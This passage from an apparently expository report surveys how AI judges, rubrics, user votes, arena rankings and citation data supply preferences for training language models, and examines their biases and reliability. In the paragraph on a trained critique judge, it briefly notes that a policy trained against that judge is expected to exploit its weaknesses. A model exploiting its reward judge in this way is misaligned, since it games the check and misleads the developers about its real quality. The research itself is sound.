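Some judges were very consistent but biased towards one position. Norman and colleagues measured position bias on a scale where zero means no bias and 0.5 means the judge always picks the same position. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.19 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125, although both gave almost the same verdicts when shown the same pairs again. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.002. Asking a judge the same question several times won't reveal this bias, but swapping the two outputs will. A preference for longer answers, which was a serious problem in 2023, had almost disappeared in all 21 models, at least under the one set of instructions the researchers used.

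AI judges can also agree on a standard that people don't share. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three AI judges with three people who assessed legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, agreement among the AI judges had an alpha of 0.41, compared with only 0.09 among the people. Each AI judge's scores correlated weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). These correlations may understate how good the judges are, because the people agreed so little that their average is mostly noise. Even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5. The study still shows that agreement between AI judges is poor evidence that they are right.

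Training requires judgements of text written by models, which some AI judges assess less well than human writing. *BenGER* (2026) had models grade solutions to German law problems and used a version of the alternative annotator test with one expert's grades as the standard. GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people, beating 60% of the human reviewers, but it beat none of them on solutions written by models. A developer who checked the judge only on human writing would have learned little about how it would behave in training.

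*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found something similar with critiques of arguments in areas such as philosophy and decision theory. Qwen 3.6-27B, which had no special training for the task, gave top ratings to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert considered nearly worthless, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques by people. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because AI judges had helped select the model-written critiques for the dataset, so the bad ones that remained were partly those that AI judges tend to overrate.

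A few hundred expert ratings corrected much of this. After training on 343 critiques, the model gave no worthless critique a top rating. Longer training on 262 critiques roughly halved its error in ranking critiques, from 0.111 to 0.053. The gains in English held when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the model hadn't merely memorised a style. But nobody has yet trained a policy against this judge, and its developers expect that a policy would learn to exploit many weaknesses in it.

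### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. To judge a summary of a contract, a lawyer might ask whether it names both parties, gives the contract's end date and mentions the penalty for ending the contract early. The lawyer writes these questions once, and a model checks each new summary against them and adds up the points.

Rubrics extend training to professional work that programs can't check, and they also let data companies sell an expert's judgement in a form that a developer can reuse. If a lawyer earns $125 an hour and spends two hours on a rubric, it costs $250. The same money would pay for about 62 comparisons at the speed lawyers worked for *JudgmentBench*. A policy may write hundreds of answers to one prompt during training, and a model can grade all of them against the same rubric.

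The saving depends on a model doing the grading. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took about five times as long per document to apply a rubric as to make comparisons, though they had sometimes already read the documents they were comparing. If people have to do all the judging, comparisons are much cheaper.

How well a model applies a rubric seems to depend on how much the rubric leaves to judgment. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people and two AI judges used the same written rules to decide whether AI responses met research integrity standards. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8% of responses (kappa 0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5% (kappa 0.87).

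In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) got much worse results from a rubric with broad criteria such as correctness, relevance and clarity. Two small models used it to score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Their scores correlated with people's at only 0.28 and 0.34, even though the scores from nine people agreed closely. Both models were consistent, giving more than 90% of answers exactly the same score three times in a row. But they were older and far smaller than the judges in *SciIntBench*, so the broad criteria may not be the main reason they did badly.

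Even a perfectly applied checklist misses some of what experts care about. A joke can improve a correct answer and make a wrong one more irritating. If the rubric gives every joke one point, it is wrong about the second case, and if it deducts a point, it is wrong about the first. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, deal with this by adding conditional rules to a weighted checklist:

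$$U = \sum_k w_k x_k + \sum_r \alpha_r \phi_r$$

Here $x_k$ is the difference between two research proposals on criterion $k$, such as novelty or generality, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Each $\phi_r$ records whether a conditional rule applies to one proposal and not the other, and $\alpha_r$ is how much that rule counts. The first proposal wins if the total is positive. Fan and colleagues found that these rules recovered some researchers' preferences that no change to the fixed weights could recover.

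Writing more rules won't help if experts can't say what they respond to, which may have been true of most of Lin and colleagues' business experts. An expert may notice that a plan is unrealistic without having thought to include "realistic" in the rubric. Comparisons can capture such reactions, so it is worth collecting some alongside a rubric and seeing where the two disagree.

### Choices made by users

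A user knows what they wanted from a prompt, whereas a paid rater has to guess. ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two answers and asks which they prefer, which gives OpenAI preference data without paying anyone. But users have no reason to choose carefully. The developer also can't easily check their choices against other people's, because each user writes their own prompts and hardly anyone else sees the same pair.

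Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while those who click at random will choose it half the time. If careful users choose it with probability $\mu$, then a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

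Attentiveness runs from 0 for a random clicker to 1 for a careful user. Suppose a careful user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time ($\mu = 0.74$) and someone else chooses it 62% of the time. That person's attentiveness is then (0.62 − 0.5)/(0.74 − 0.5), or 0.5. After 50 choices, though, this estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.3, which is too large to judge one person reliably. Cai and Li get more from the data by estimating how attentiveness varies across all users, then using that to interpret each person's record.

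In four tests, removing the least attentive fifth of users before DPO raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points, even though it left less data. But the users were simulated and differed only in how carefully they chose. A real user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and so would one whose questions are so easy that both models answer them well. The method could therefore discard people for having unusual tastes or needs.

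Public arenas collect users' choices more openly. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes the resulting ranking. Developers can also train models on the votes, as Nvidia did with its reward models.

Arena votes are also some of the best evidence for asking people to compare instead of grade. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's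 share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

This is probably because better models raised people's expectations. Individual voters became harsher over time, although the researchers could identify voters only by network address. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. A developer who combines thumbs-up ratings from different years would therefore mix different standards, but choices between two answers are much less affected. A developer who needs absolute ratings can keep some old models in use and measure how their ratings drift. When Chen and colleagues corrected each model's trend using votes on other models, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

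### The trouble with arena rankings

A public ranking gives companies a reason to aim for votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena's records from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs.

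Choosing the best of several scores raises the published score even if the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of comparisons, but it can still move a model several places up the ranking.

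Companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. In their training experiments, raising the share of arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited, so a company could climb the ranking without making its model much better in general.

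Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the arena, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than its rivals. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their motives, though. They recommend that the arena publish every score and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time.

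Equal treatment wouldn't make the rankings reliable, though. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing very few votes can change which model comes first. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reviews other criticisms, including that a single ranking hides differences between tasks and that voters reward answers that seem helpful without checking whether they are true. Someone voting on a medical answer, for example, may be unable to tell whether it is right.

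### Citations as comparisons

Scientists compare each other's work when they decide what to cite. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, turned these decisions into preference data. They started with 2.1 million papers from the arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and paired papers from the same field and year. In each pair, the paper with significantly more citations counted as the winner. This produced 720,341 pairs without any new human judgments.

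The researchers trained language models to read two titles and abstracts, reason about them and predict the winner, rewarding them only for correct predictions. In testing, each model saw every pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. On 1,000 test pairs, the best model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before this training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%. These pairs are easier than many that a funding committee faces, because one paper in each pair had clearly attracted more citations.

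Tong and colleagues then checked whether the judge had learned something more general than the habits of its training data:

- On 904 pairs of papers published in 2025, after the training period, it scored 83.1%.
- On 611 pairs from a machine-learning conference, it picked the paper with the better peer-review scores 88.5% of the time.
- On 599 pairs ranked by online attention, it scored 86.3%.
- A version trained only on computer science papers also improved in mathematics, physics and other fields.
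- The gains remained when the researchers matched papers by author and institution, or by topic, so the judge wasn't just recognising famous names or fashionable subjects.

They then used a smaller, 4-billion-parameter judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. The model read a highly cited paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of the others that it beat. After training, a model with 30 billion parameters produced a better idea than its untrained version for 81.5% of test papers, according to a majority vote of three other AI models.

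Most of that gain did not depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used the same small judge before it had learned from citations, the resulting model still won 73.0% of the time. Training the judge on 720,000 pairs of papers added 8.5 points. No people judged the ideas in this test or carried them out, so it is unknown whether they would lead to good research.

### Popularity, merit and individual taste

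A judge trained on citations learns to predict citations. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly picks a paper on an optimisation method over one on generating training data. Its stated reasons include the publication dates, the topic and "citation momentum". These are sensible grounds for forecasting citations, but momentum has nothing to do with the quality of the work. The peer-review result is better evidence that the judge recognises merit, because reviewers read the papers. But reviewers and citing authors belong to the same community and may share its fashions. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first, so a judge trained on early counts could learn to reject them.

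In *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, the blogger philosophybear had two Claude models score 57 entries to a review contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The models' ranking correlated with the readers' votes at 0.76, and four of the five finalists in the sample were in the models' top five. The models ranked the other finalist, an essay on early clinical trials, 19th. Philosophybear suspects that readers liked it because the blog's author is a doctor and many readers have medical backgrounds, in which case the vote partly reflected who the readers were. Philosophybear also warns against using AI as the only way to find good writing, because a model that predicted the crowd perfectly would also reproduce its bad taste.

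Citations combine the choices of thousands of researchers, who may want different things. Fan and colleagues had seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compare 15 pairs of research proposals. Some made opposite choices on the same pair, particularly when each proposal was stronger on a different criterion. Two researchers may agree about how novel and how useful each proposal is, but one may prefer a new concept and the other a method with many uses. A single judge trained on citations can't predict both choices correctly.

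Fan and colleagues start with the community's record, using evidence that appears after a proposal, such as later papers and citations, to teach a model how to assess proposals and what researchers generally prefer. They then use 15 comparisons from each researcher to adjust the weights and add conditional rules for that person. Even with so few comparisons, the method could reproduce sharply different tastes, and in an interactive study its personalised rankings brought up more proposals that people went on to explore. Seven researchers are too few to show how well this would work in other fields, but the approach requires far less judging from each person than training a personal reward model from scratch.
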